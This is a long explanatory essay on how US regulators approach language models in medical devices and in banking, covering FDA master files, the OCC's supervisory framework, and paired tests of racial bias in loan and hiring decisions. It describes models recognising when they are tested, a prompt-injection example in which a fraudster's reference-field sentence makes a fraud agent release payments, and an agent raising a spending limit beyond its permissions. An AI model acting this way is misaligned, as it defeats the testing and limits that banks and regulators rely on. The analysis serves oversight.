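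Hospitals can't easily fill that gap. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that monitoring standards are still looser than they should be. She said vendors are responsible for keeping their products working well but don't always do so.

The FDA is already trying something similar on a small scale. MedTech Dive describes a pilot called TEMPO, in which companies can sell devices without prior authorisation while they collect data from real use. One participant, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioural therapy through phone calls with an AI voice agent.

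Updates make monitoring even harder. A company can file a predetermined change control plan, which describes future changes so that it doesn't need a new application for each one. Hall Render points out that these plans fit generative AI awkwardly, because companies can't fully specify many changes beforehand. The developer of the foundation model may also change it without the device maker's involvement. Innolitics has proposed running a fixed test every night to detect such changes. The test should quickly catch a change that affects many answers, but could easily miss one that affects only rare cases. Device makers can also ask developers for contracts that keep a version available and require notice of updates.

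### What the foundation model's developer would disclose

A company that builds a device on another company's model often knows little about how that company trained it. To address this, the FDA proposes a Foundation Model Device Master File. The model's developer would send confidential information directly to the FDA and could then authorise particular device makers to refer to it in their applications. FDA reviewers would read the file, but the device makers wouldn't necessarily see it. Brigid Bondoc, a lawyer quoted by MedTech Dive, compares this to a manufacturer of gel capsules that tells the FDA what its capsules contain without telling the drug companies that use them.

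Hall Render lists what a file might include:

- the model's architecture and the origins of its training data
- its supported uses, known limitations and ways of failing
- its results on health benchmarks, including results for different groups of patients
- its safety filters, commitments about updates, and whether logs are available for audit

The file wouldn't clear the model for any medical use. Each device maker would still have to show that its own product is safe and effective.

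Filing would be voluntary, and Innolitics reports that the FDA mentions developers' "limited incentive to disclose". A developer would hand over trade secrets and perhaps commit to giving notice of updates, without getting clearance for anything. Device makers can already build on its model without a file, and medical devices are probably a small part of a large developer's business. Innolitics thinks a file could give a developer an advantage over competitors. That seems plausible only if applications that refer to a file pass review more easily, which the FDA hasn't promised.

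In Casper and colleagues' terms, a master file would give the FDA development records but not access to the model's internals. Reviewers couldn't use the listed items to fit a probe, steer the model or compare its weights with an earlier version. The records would also be incomplete, because they would describe where the training data came from without including the data itself. A reviewer therefore couldn't search the data for false vaccine articles like those that Alber and colleagues planted. The developer might report what its own staff found when they examined the model, but the FDA would have to trust that report.

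The arrangement also means that the device maker, which is responsible for safety, may be unable to read the list of known failures, as may the hospital. A developer could fix this by publishing the list and keeping only the commercially sensitive details confidential.

### UpDoc: a conversation around a fixed protocol

On 23 December 2025 the FDA issued clearance K253281 for a product from UpDoc, a company that uses AI to follow up with patients between appointments. Innolitics describes the product as a conversational model around a deterministic protocol, meaning fixed rules that always give the same result for the same inputs. The product's function is narrow, and clinicians supervise it.

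UpDoc used the 510(k) route, which the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* says is for moderate-risk devices. The applicant has to show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on the market. This differs from showing that a model is as competent as a clinician, and it is presumably easier to do when the medical decision follows fixed rules.

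This design makes testing easier. In a hypothetical insulin device, a model asks a patient for this morning's blood sugar and current dose, and fixed rules then calculate the new dose. If blood sugar can be any whole number from 70 to 400 and the dose any whole number from 1 to 60 units, there are 19,860 combinations. Engineers can test all of them, so they can catch errors in the rules that affect only rare combinations.

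The fixed protocol makes the medical calculation checkable, but the conversation still needs testing because the calculation depends on the information the model collects. If the patient says "one fifteen" and the model records 150, the rules will correctly calculate a dose for the wrong number. Having the device read the number back for confirmation would catch many such mistakes. The model might also fail to pass on that the patient felt faint yesterday, or it might answer a question about another drug that the rules don't cover. Testers would look for these errors under "gathering information" and "staying within its role" in the FDA's list.

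A chart summary can't get the same protection, because the model's text is the product and there is no short list of correct outputs. At most, fixed software could add particular items, such as the allergy list.

Officials don't seem to regard UpDoc as a precedent for generative AI. A spokesperson for the US health department told MedTech Dive that the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component, but none yet that used generative AI. But Innolitics presents UpDoc as proof that a language model can get clearance. Both could be right if the FDA treats the protocol as the device and the conversation as a way of entering data. MedTech Dive also interviewed UpDoc's chief executive, but doesn't explain the discrepancy.

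### Licensing a use without looking inside

The comparison with clinicians supports a broader argument. *The Open-Box Fallacy*, a position paper by Konrad, Adam and colleagues (2026), argues that regulators can license a use of AI without understanding how the model works. Before a hospital lets a surgeon operate, it needs evidence that she is competent in a defined role, a record of her results, someone to hold liable, and a way to stop her practising, but it doesn't need a theory of how she thinks. The paper concludes that a regulator who refuses to license AI until someone has explained its internals holds AI to a different standard from human experts.

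They would instead require six things of each use: a defined purpose, a way to check outputs, monitoring, a named responsible party, a way for affected people to appeal, and conditions for withdrawing permission. Each gets a score $v_i$ of 1 if it is present and well documented, and 0 if not. The result for a deployment $d$ is

$$\mathrm{VC}_{\min}(d)=\min_i v_i(d),$$

so a single zero blocks authorisation. An average would give a hospital with five of the six a score of 0.83 and hide the fact that, for instance, nobody is monitoring the device. The rule is simple to apply, but it makes "well documented" very important. A monitoring plan that samples too few summaries to find dangerous omissions could still score 1.

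Konrad and colleagues also use this scheme to rate current regulation, and their results count against the FDA's trade. They rate medicine high on three of the six requirements, medium on two, and low on monitoring. Their main evidence is a 2024 review of 692 AI devices that the FDA had allowed on the market. Only 62 (9.0%) had documents that included a prospective study for surveillance after sale. Some companies may monitor their devices without mentioning it in those documents. Even so, monitoring appears to be the weakest part of the FDA's system, and the FDA would be relying on it more heavily.

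Their argument against relying on internals is less convincing. They cite a clinical study in which researchers detected hazards from a model's activations much better than the model's outputs dealt with them, with a gap of 53 percentage points. They take this to show that understanding a model doesn't give control over it. But a hospital could still use a probe to alert clinicians to dangerous cases that the model's answers ignore, even if nobody knows how to correct the model. The probe's value would depend on how many false alarms it raised.

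They concede that examining a model's internals is plausibly the most direct way to detect deceptive objectives, and that regulators need it wherever it is the only reliable signal. Their position is close to that of Casper and colleagues, who say that testing with prompts alone is insufficient but don't claim that examining internals would be enough. The remaining disagreement is about whether a regulator may approve an ordinary medical use without examining internals.

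One reply is that clinicians, unlike models, share a human background with their examiners. A medical exam can be short because examiners can assume a great deal about anyone who sits it. A doctor who can adjust a dose for failing kidneys can surely also read a number from a chart, so nobody tests that separately. Examiners can't make such assumptions about language models. Konrad and colleagues themselves cite research in which models recognised letters but couldn't reliably count them. More seriously, in Bean and colleagues' study, two people with nearly the same symptoms of a brain haemorrhage got opposite advice, which would be very unlikely from a doctor.

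Konrad and colleagues argue for licensing each use separately because models' abilities are uneven. Separate licensing addresses a model that is good at one task and bad at another, but those two people brought the model the same task. Supervising a model is also harder without the shared background. A senior doctor knows what inexperienced doctors tend to get wrong, but may have little idea which mistakes to expect from a model.

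The reply shows that a model needs far more testing than a doctor, but not that testers must examine its internals. Testers can give a model 100,000 cases and repeat any of them, which they couldn't do with a doctor. In the experiments with planted flaws, tools for examining internals usually added little to thorough prompt testing, so they can't yet be relied on to find the gaps either.

Models may also detect when someone is testing them. Konrad and colleagues cite a benchmark in which Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 at distinguishing transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. People scored 0.92. Doctors also know when they are sitting an exam, which is one reason they have to practise under supervision as well. Shadow deployment is a rough equivalent for a model, since it uses real cases and gives the model fewer clues that it's a test.

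### The comments and the next step

The FDA received more than 500 comments, and their advice varied widely, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that they came from patients, healthcare providers and device companies. Some of the disagreement is about products that the proposal wouldn't cover. Luis Gil Abinader of Generation Patient, a non-profit for young adults with chronic conditions, told MedTech Dive that he wants more oversight of chatbots, whether or not companies market them for health. General chatbots don't currently fall under the FDA's authority.

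Rick Abramson, who directs the FDA centre that wrote the paper, has said the goal is "formal policy guidance", according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. He expects both general guidance and narrower documents on difficult topics. Covington warns that the guidance could take months or years. The FDA published a discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, and the main guidance came years later. In the meantime, it made policy through individual decisions. For example, it accepted the first change control plans in 2020, before Congress had explicitly authorised them.

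The FDA's next decisions on generative AI may concern radiology. In 2026 it gave "breakthrough" status to two products that draft chest X-ray reports for a radiologist to check, Cognita Chest X-Ray in March and Aidoc's First Read in June. This status can speed up development and review, but it isn't permission to sell the products. Their output is free text, unlike UpDoc's protocol, so the FDA will have to decide how much evidence it needs about errors that a radiologist might not notice.

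## What bank supervisors ask of language models

US bank supervisors wrote guidance on checking models long before banks used language models. In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued a document usually known by its Federal Reserve number, SR 11-7. It dealt with the statistical models that banks use to score borrowers, price loans and estimate losses. Supervisors expected people who hadn't built a model to validate it in three ways:

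- They checked its conceptual soundness, meaning whether its design, assumptions and reasoning suited its purpose.
- They monitored whether it kept working as customers, products and markets changed.
- They compared its predictions with what later happened, which is called outcomes analysis.

### Why a rented language model is hard to validate

Conceptual soundness is easiest to judge when a model is a short formula. A conventional credit score might use

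$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = b_0 + b_1x_1 + \dots + b_kx_k,$$

where $p$ is the probability that the applicant defaults, each $x$ is a fact such as income or existing debt, and each $b$ is a number estimated from past loans. If the number attached to income is positive, the model treats people with higher incomes as riskier, and the validator can ask why before the bank lends any money.

A language model that assesses loan applications has no such list of numbers to read. Its developer trained it to predict text, and no accepted theory explains why this should make it good at assessing borrowers. A bank that rents the model can't examine the weights or the training data either.

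SR 11-7 made some allowance for products whose vendors kept the code secret. A bank could rely more on sensitivity analysis (changing one input at a time) and on comparison with other models. Both are forms of prompt testing, so they work on a rented language model. For example, a bank could submit the same application with and without a disability benefit. Such tests cover only the changes that someone thought of trying, unlike the formula above, which shows how the score responds to every possible change.

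Outcomes analysis has gaps too. An applicant who is refused a loan can't show that he would have repaid it, so the bank rarely learns which refusals were mistakes. The results can also come too late to be useful for the model being tested. If the bank counts defaults in the first year of each loan and the vendor replaces the model every six months, each version will be gone before its results are complete.

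### What the April 2026 guidance leaves out

On 17 April 2026 the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced the 2011 guidance with new guidance, which the Federal Reserve numbers SR 26-2. The OCC's accompanying bulletin, *Model Risk Management* (2026), excludes generative AI and agentic AI (systems that take actions themselves) because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". It also withdraws 1997 guidance on credit scoring and a 2021 statement on models that detect money laundering. The OCC expects the new guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and says it won't criticise a bank for not complying.

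Even without the exclusion, it would have been unclear whether the new guidance covered many uses of language models. The OCC now defines a model as a complex method that turns data into "quantitative estimates", and a written assessment of an applicant isn't obviously a quantitative estimate. The exclusion also means the guidance covers only part of some systems. Suppose a language model reads an applicant's bank statements and passes a monthly income figure to a conventional credit-scoring model. The guidance covers the scoring model but not the language model, although a misread income would make the score wrong.

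The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell says the revision moves towards flexible principles and simplifies expectations for validating vendors' models. An opinion article, American Banker's *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, agrees that the 2011 guidance suited statistical models and that applying it rigidly to language models was slowing careful use. But it argues that the agencies removed the old framework without replacing it, although examiners will still ask banks how they control these systems. The Consumer Bankers Association's *The mythos moment and what it means for banking* similarly calls many of the old principles a good starting point for generative AI. This seems right for monitoring and outcomes analysis, which need only inputs, outputs and results. It is much less clear how a bank would establish the conceptual soundness of a model it rents.

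Language models are still subject to the law despite the exclusion. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) points out that a bank's duties on fair lending, disclosure and unfair or deceptive practices apply to errors that AI makes. Lenders must still give reasons for refusing credit. Tyche Consulting, which advises financial companies, says the agencies' June 2023 guidance on third parties still applies to rented models. In April the agencies also said they planned to issue a request for information soon, particularly about banks' use of generative and agentic AI.

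### The OCC's framework for examiners

On 4 November 2026 the OCC published a framework to help its examiners evaluate AI systems, which it announced in the bulletin *Super Intelligence* (2026). The name follows an executive order that replaces the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The new term would cover an ordinary customer-service chatbot and doesn't imply that a system is cleverer than people. The framework applies mainly to generative and agentic AI, in uses such as credit decisions, payments, fraud detection and customer service. The OCC used AI to help prepare the text, which a person then reviewed and approved.

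The framework sets no requirements. According to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026), the OCC doesn't expect banks to assess themselves against it. Mayer Brown's *The OCC’s Supervisory Framework For “Super Intelligence”* (2026) notes that the language is largely permissive, describing what a bank "may" document or "could" consider. Even the main principle is only that controls "could increase" with the possible consequences of a failure.

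Banks may still find the framework hard to ignore, since examiners can refer to it when they visit. American Banker notes that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the 2011 guidance was legally a rule despite its label. The OCC says the new framework is not a rule, so its practical force will depend on how examiners use it.

The OCC groups the framework's 16 components under six "pillars". The table illustrates them with a hypothetical agent that reviews payments a bank has stopped for suspected fraud and releases the ones it judges legitimate.

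| Pillar | What an examiner considers | Example for the fraud-hold agent |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Which actions the system may take | It may release stopped payments of up to $1,000 and do nothing else |
| Risk | What happens if an output or action is wrong | A thief gets the money, or an honest customer can't pay the rent |
| Control | What prevents unauthorised or unsafe actions | Separate software enforces the $1,000 limit |
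| Oversight | Who monitors the system and who is accountable for it | A named manager checks the number of releases every hour |
| Resilience | How the bank contains a failure and keeps working | Staff can switch the agent off and review payments themselves |
| Assurance | What evidence shows that the controls work | Testers try to make the agent release a $5,000 payment |

The OCC suggests defining a system's purpose in testable terms. According to Mayer Brown, it adds that a bank may treat any action outside that purpose as a control failure, even if the action looks reasonable. For example, the fraud-hold agent might decide that a payment is legitimate and raise the customer's daily spending limit to let the payment through. The agent would then have used a power that nobody meant to give it. The bank can find such cases by comparing the agent's log with the list of permitted actions,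 without judging whether each decision was sensible.

### Four risk tiers

Examiners can place each use in one of four illustrative tiers. Steptoe lists seven factors they would weigh: the consequences of the decision, whether anyone can reverse it, its effect on customers or finances, the system's autonomy, the sensitivity of the data, explainability, and provenance, which includes whether the bank built the model or rents it. The FDA's proposed grid for medical devices has only two scales.

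Jones Day's *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026) describes Tier 4, the lowest, as covering tools that people control and that expose no customer or financial data. Tier 1, the critical tier, covers systems with significant autonomy that can affect customers or finances. Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026) reports that the OCC's Tier 1 includes real-time credit decisions, while Tier 2 includes AI-assisted underwriting and messages that an AI agent sends to customers on its own initiative.

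The same language model could therefore be in Tier 1 if it decides on loans and in Tier 2 if it advises a loan officer. The lower tier makes sense only if the officer can catch the model's mistakes. An officer who reads the model's assessment but not the bank statements can't tell that the assessment has left out a source of income.

Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026) lists systems that release fraud holds among the uses that may get closer attention. If the hypothetical agent acts alone, it would probably belong in Tier 1, because it handles sensitive data, a wrong release can cost thousands of dollars, and the bank may be unable to recover the payment. If the agent only recommends releases and an analyst makes each decision, it looks more like the AI-assisted underwriting in Tier 2. If the agent also texts customers about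 their payments, those messages are a separate Tier 2 use, and the agent might wrongly promise that the money will arrive tomorrow.

According to Greenberg Traurig, the OCC gives no formula for combining the seven factors and no fixed list of controls for each tier. Two examiners could therefore rate the same agent differently, and device makers have the same fear about the FDA's grid. An agent's tier can also change while the model stays the same. If the bank raised the agent's limit from $1,000 to $50,000, the earlier risk assessment would no longer be adequate.

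### Human approval

The OCC distinguishes a "human in the loop", who approves each action before it happens, from a "human on the loop", who watches the system act by itself and can step in. National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks’ Use of “Super Intelligence”* stresses that reviewers need the expertise, information, authority and capacity to reject an action, so a reviewer who clicks a button to approve one isn't necessarily providing oversight.

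It is easy to underestimate how many analysts are needed to review an agent's decisions. If the bank stops 2,000 payments a day, one analyst approving every decision in an eight-hour shift would have about 14 seconds for each. At five minutes each, the bank would need 21 analysts, which may be as many as it employed before it bought the agent. Monitoring the agent needs fewer people, but if payments leave the bank within seconds, someone who notices a wrong release will be too late to stop that payment and can only prevent later ones.

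A bank could have analysts approve only payments above a threshold. This uses their time well if the large payments are the risky ones. A fraudster who learns the threshold will split the money into smaller payments, so the bank also has to watch the total sent to each recipient.

### What the testing can show

The OCC suggests more testing than a single check before launch. Greenberg Traurig's list of suggested tests includes adversarial testing, red teaming (in which people deliberately attack the system) and using a language model to grade outputs. National Law Review adds that tests should account for invented facts, changes in the model and different responses to similar prompts. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) explains that the amount of testing and the independence of the testers can depend on how much is at stake.

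These methods can produce good evidence about a fraud-hold agent's ordinary mistakes. Suppose 200 of the 2,000 payments stopped each day are fraudulent. To support a claim that the agent releases fewer than one in 1,000 fraudulent payments, the bank needs about 3,000 confirmed cases of fraud, none of which the agent released. It would collect that many in 15 days and may already have them in its records.

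The bank also has to count the legitimate payments that the agent wrongly keeps on hold. If that happens to 2% of the 1,800 legitimate payments, 36 customers a day can't use their money. An average accuracy of 98% would not show whether most of the 36 get their wages from the same employer, whose payments the agent flags as suspicious. Morrison Foerster reports that the OCC wants monitoring to cover both average performance and infrequent events that could cause serious harm.

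Past cases are a poor guide to deliberate attacks. In prompt injection, an attacker puts text into data that the model will read, hoping that the model will treat it as an instruction. A fraudster might discover that the agent releases any payment whose reference field contains a particular sentence about a branch manager's approval. No honest customer writes that sentence, so 3,000 old cases wouldn't include it, but the fraudster can put it in every payment from then on. Red teamers might find the sentence, but it might also cause a second language model that checks the agent's work to approve the payment.

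### Limits that work whatever the model does

A bank can restrict the damage without finding the trigger. Greenberg Traurig lists the controls that the OCC mentions for agents, which include the narrowest permissions that the job allows, rate limits, circuit breakers that stop an agent automatically, and kill switches. If ordinary software outside the model enforces the limits, the most that wrong releases can cost is

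$$L_{\max} = r \times c \times t,$$

where $r$ is the number of payments the agent may release per hour, $c$ is the largest payment it may release, and $t$ is the number of hours before someone stops it. With 100 payments an hour, a limit of $1,000 and two hours to react, the maximum is $200,000. This holds for any trigger, including those that testers have never thought of.

The weak point is the time $t$. A fraudster might slip a few payments a day among the legitimate ones without setting off a circuit breaker. If nobody noticed for 30 days, the formula's upper limit would be $72 million. The actual loss would be much smaller, but a limit that high would not be reassuring. The OCC warns about agents that stay operational while they take inappropriate actions, and a screen that shows only whether the software is running wouldn't reveal this.

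Rate limits also don't help a customer whose wages are on hold. When a circuit breaker stops the agent, all 2,000 payments a day have to wait for staff. The OCC therefore suggests that banks test their fallback arrangements. Here, a test would quickly show whether the bank still had 21 trained analysts available.

### No role for examining internals

According to the law firms, the OCC relies on limits, records, monitoring and human approval, and doesn't ask banks to examine a model's weights or activations. All the kinds of testing that Greenberg Traurig names are tests of outputs. The framework borrows from the guidance on conventional models. Morrison Foerster reports that some of that guidance's principles "may be instructive" for developing, validating and monitoring language models, but that banks may need to adapt them to systems that change often or give varying answers.

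Explainability comes closest to requiring banks to examine a model's internal workings. It is one of the seven factors for the tiers, and Legal 500 reports that the OCC's test is whether someone can trace an output to a rationale that satisfies legal duties, such as telling an applicant why the bank refused credit. The test does not prescribe a method, so a bank might try to meet it with the model's own written explanation, which need not reflect what caused the decision.

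Leaving internals out is reasonable for the fraud-hold agent, because most of the harm consists of payments that the bank can count and cap. It is harder to defend for a model that assesses loan applicants. If the model gives slightly worse assessments to people with disability benefits, it stays within its permissions and triggers no rate limit or kill switch. The bank has to find the pattern by comparing outcomes or changing one fact at a time. Examining internals might suggest which fact to change, though the experiments with planted flaws provide only limited evidence that it would.

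Data and model poisoning are among the threats the OCC identifies, according to another article in the National Law Review. A bank that rents its model depends on the developer to look for poisoning. If the developer misses it, the bank can only limit what the model is able to do.

### Vendors and their suppliers

A bank remains accountable for a system that someone else built or runs. Greenberg Traurig notes that this accountability extends to "fourth parties". For instance, a bank may buy fraud software from a vendor that built it on another company's foundation model. The bank has no contract with that company and may not know when the model changes.

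The OCC doubts that conventional service agreements and security reviews are enough. National Law Review lists what banks might consider instead:

- how much access a vendor's agents have to bank systems and customer data, and whether the bank can see what they do
- whether the vendor must give notice before it changes the model
- who pays when a model's error harms a customer
- whether the bank may test, restrict or stop the system

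Mayer Brown advises banks to write an agent's limits into the contract, including the point at which it must stop and ask a person. For example, a customer-service agent might be allowed to answer questions and book appointments but not to waive fees or issue refunds. This is the firm's advice, not the OCC's. Such a contract settles who is responsible, but the bank still needs software that stops the agent from issuing refunds.

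Banks would have to negotiate for this information themselves, without anything like the FDA's proposed master file. A large bank may be able to demand notice of every update, while a small one may have to accept the vendor's standard terms.

Several banks may also depend on the same model, a risk the OCC calls concentration. A sentence that tricks one bank's fraud agent could then work at the others. If 50 banks each capped their losses at $200,000, a fraudster could still take $10 million in total.

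### Records for investigation and repair

The OCC suggests that banks keep enough records to reconstruct an AI system's significant actions, according to the second National Law Review article. For the fraud-hold agent, the bank would record the payment details it received, its instructions, the model version, its output, and any human approval.

These records matter most when the bank has to correct a mistake. Legal 500 reports that after a failure, banks may identify everyone affected, assess the harm to each person and have someone independent confirm that the repair is complete. A bank that has stored the reference fields can search a month of releases for the fraudster's sentence in minutes, but if it has stored only the decisions, staff may have to check some 54,000 released payments one by one.

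Full records create a privacy risk because they contain customers' financial details. Greenberg Traurig notes that the OCC flags sensitive information in prompts and logs. A bank therefore has to decide how long to keep the records and who may read them. If it deletes them after 30 days, it may be unable to trace what happened to customers who complain in the third month.

Records also can't fully explain a decision. They show the model's input and output, but running the same input again may give a different answer, and the vendor may have withdrawn the version the bank used. A bank that wants to investigate the cause of a decision needs an agreement that keeps old versions available.

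### Other supervisors

US state supervisors published their own risk-based framework for AI in September 2026, as Steptoe reports. Unlike the April guidance, Britain's and Canada's general guidance on models covers AI. The Bank of England's supervisory statement SS1/23, which took effect in May 2024, applies to banks permitted to use their own models to calculate how much capital they need. Its definition of a model covers qualitative outputs, which can include a written loan assessment. Canada's Guideline E-23, due to take effect in May 2027, explicitly includes AI and machine learning and covers insurers as well as banks. Banks in both countries must therefore still work out how to validate a language model whose internals they may be unable to see.

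## Checking the reasons behind a loan decision

Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a US lender that refuses credit must give the applicant the specific principal reasons or explain how to get them. The reasons must be the ones the lender actually used. With a conventional credit score, a lender can work out which items lowered the applicant's score the most, but a language model provides no such breakdown.

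The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) amended Regulation B, effective 21 July 2026. CFPB's *Final Rule* (2026) lists its subjects as disparate impact, the discouragement of applicants, and special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups, and does not include the duty to give reasons.

Disparate impact occurs when a seemingly neutral rule, such as a minimum loan size, hurts one group more than others. The amended regulation no longer counts this as discrimination under the Act. Orrick's *CFPB finalizes amendments to Regulation B, eliminating disparate-impact liability provisions* (2026) reports that most of the roughly 64,500 comments opposed the change. KPMG (2026) notes that the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages, and state disparate-impact laws remain unchanged. According to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement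 Standards* (2026), it is unclear whether courts will accept the CFPB's reading of the Act.

Treating a loan applicant worse because of race is still illegal. But Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) reports that the CFPB now looks for direct evidence of intentional discrimination. Such evidence may not exist when a language model makes the decision, because the bank's staff may not have intended the model to consider race. A test that changes only the applicant's race can at least show whether the model's decision depends on race.

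### Why asking the model isn't enough

If a loan officer asks a model why it refused an application, the model writes a new explanation that fits the application and the refusal, without looking up what caused the decision. Suppose it refuses a Black applicant and cites debt payments that take up 45% of her income, which is true and a sensible reason. If the model approves an otherwise identical application from a white applicant, debt doesn't fully explain the refusal.

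A model's chain of thought comes before its decision and can influence it, but it can also leave out a factor that affected the decision. In a study of hiring decisions, *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) found 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the candidate's apparent race or gender changed. The model's reasoning did not mention race or gender in any of the 63 cases, though by the rule of three it might do so in up to about 5% of such cases. Three other models also never mentioned race or gender in tests where they favoured one group.

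The rate of omission varies too much between tasks for a rate measured on one to be applied to another. In Wang and colleagues' biased medical models, for example, the reasoning mentioned race far more often than age. Karvonen and Marks suggest that written reasoning may be more accurate on problems a model can't solve without it. But models can screen résumés and make many loan decisions without it.

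A model's general assurance is even weaker evidence. Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*, asked OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo whether it would discriminate when evaluating loan applications. It answered that it relied on objective criteria. They then tested it on a thousand applications.

### Paired applications

The test adapts an old method for studying discrimination, in which researchers send employers matching résumés under different names. Bowen and colleagues took 1,000 real US mortgage applications from 2022 and made six versions of each, combining two races with three credit scores (640, 715 and 790). For each version, GPT-4 Turbo recommended whether to approve the loan and what interest rate to charge. They then fitted the equation

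$$y_{i,m} = \beta_C C_{i,m} + \beta_B B_{i,m} + \phi_i + u_{i,m},$$

where $y$ is the recommendation for version $m$ of application $i$, $C$ is the credit score, $B$ is 1 for a Black applicant and 0 for a white one, and $u$ is the remaining error. The term $\phi_i$ absorbs everything the six versions share, such as income and the size of the loan. The coefficient $\beta_B$ therefore compares each application only with copies of itself.

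GPT-4 Turbo recommended approval 8.5 percentage points less often for Black applicants. A credit score 61 points higher raised approvals by 4.3 percentage points, so being Black had about the same effect as having a credit score $61 \times 8.5/4.3 \approx 120$ points lower. The gap was wider for people with weak credit. At a score of 654, it was 13.3 percentage points for approvals and about 0.47 percentage points for interest rates. On an average loan of $334,000, the higher rate would cost a Black borrower about $35,700 over 30 years.

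The table shows the average gaps under different conditions. A basis point is one hundredth of a percentage point.

| What the prompt contained | Approval gap (percentage points) | Interest rate gap (basis points) |
|---|---|---|
| Race stated | 8.5 | 35 |
| Race stated, with an instruction to "use no bias" | None detected | 14 |
| Race stated, with a reminder of fair lending laws | About 2.5 | About 25 |
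| No race, but a name associated with one race | 1.3 | 10 |
| No race, but a city with many or few Black residents | None detected | 6 |

A lender wouldn't normally give a model an applicant's race, so the results for names and cities are more realistic. They are also harder to interpret, because a name or city may suggest something besides race. Bowen and colleagues don't expect banks to use unmodified general models for mortgage decisions, but they point out that customer-service chatbots routinely receive names and addresses.

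The researchers repeated the main test on seven other models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. All eight models recommended higher interest rates for Black applicants, though the gap in approvals varied by model. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus gave usable answers to only 74% of the prompts about Black applicants, but to nearly all of those about white applicants. If a bank's software sent unanswered applications to a slower queue, these refusals would themselves put Black applicants at a disadvantage. All of these models were available by April 2024, so the sizes of the gaps are weak evidence about current models.

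The gaps didn't reflect a difference in risk. In another sample of 1,000 mortgages, Black and white borrowers fell behind on payments about equally often. When GPT-4 Turbo wasn't given the borrowers' race, it recommended similar rates for both groups after Bowen and colleagues adjusted for credit risk. It recommended substantially higher rates for Black borrowers when their race was included.

Bowen and colleagues conclude that lenders can test for disparities and reduce them with simple instructions. But their prompt contained only a short list of facts about the loan, and an instruction that works with such a list may fail with a long file of letters and bank statements.

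A small average gap can hide differences that cancel out. *Social Group Bias in AI Finance* (2025) therefore also counts how many applicant profiles get a different interest rate when only race changes. If a model charges half of Black applicants more and the other half less, the average gap may be zero, but race still affects every one of their rates.

### Fair decisions from a model that still registers race

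Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, ran a paired test on a more recent model, Google's Gemma-3-12B. They work at the Bank of England but write in their own names. They invented 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications. The two applications in each pair were identical except that one had a name associated with Black Americans and the other a name associated with white Americans. The model approved about 27% of the applications in each group.

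Only 22 pairs got different decisions, with 12 favouring the white name and 10 the Black name. This is good evidence against a large gap. If the pairs are treated as independent, the 95% range for the gap runs from about half a percentage point in favour of Black applicants to three quarters of a point against them. When decisions change this rarely, a lender would need about 4,600 pairs for an 80% chance of detecting a gap of half a point. That is practical because a program can count approvals without anyone grading text. The lender should also swap one white name for another to see how many decisions change when only the name changes, not the race it suggests.

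Tripathy and Buckmann then compared the activations for the two applications in each pair. The average difference grew through the model's layers and almost disappeared in the last one. To test whether this difference could affect decisions, they used steering: they multiplied the difference by a strength $\alpha$ and added the result to the activations at one layer. At some middle layers, steering with $\alpha = 40$ turned nearly all of the 32 approved white-name applications they tested into refusals. Steering in the opposite direction had little effect on refused Black-name applications. In another model, Qwen2.5-14B, steering mainly changed decisions for Black-name applicants.

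The near-total reversal came at an $\alpha$ of 40, which adds 40 times the average difference that a change of name normally makes. This shows that the direction can affect decisions, but not that it does so in ordinary use. The difference from a late layer had a stronger effect, reversing every decision at an $\alpha$ of 10 when added at a middle layer. But its values are also much larger, so this comparison doesn't show that the late layers hold a purer signal of race.

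Changing the instructions gave better evidence of a practical problem. Tripathy and Buckmann had another language model search for wording that would lower approvals for Black applicants without explicitly asking for racial bias. In the most successful of four searches, Gemma approved 37.6% of white-name applicants and 10.0% of Black-name applicants in a new set of 500 pairs. In the least successful, it approved 19.6% and 17.8%. A bank is unlikely to write the worst wording by accident, but an ordinary revision could still introduce a smaller gap.

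Tripathy and Buckmann conclude that auditing outputs isn't sufficient. Their results show that a model that is fair with one set of instructions may not be fair with another. But testing outputs with the new instructions would have exposed this, so a lender without access to the weights can repeat the paired test whenever it changes the instructions. Examining the internals did show that Gemma might be easy to push into bias, which the original paired test couldn't show.

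### Removing race and gender from a hiring model

Karvonen and Marks went further and tried to stop models from using race and gender, though in hiring rather than credit decisions. They gave models 111 real résumés from information technology, with names that suggested a Black or white man or woman, and asked whether to invite the candidate to interview. Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias, ranging from a short legal reminder to detailed principles of fair hiring. The gaps below are averages over the four instructions.

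With a simple prompt, the instructions worked, and racial gaps in four open models stayed below two percentage points. Karvonen and Marks then added realistic context: a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With Meta's details, the gap for Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 to 11 points. Three commercial models, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, had gaps of 6 to 9 points. The gap disappeared when the commercial models had to write out their reasoning first, but it returned when the prompt also limited them to accepting the top 10% of candidates.

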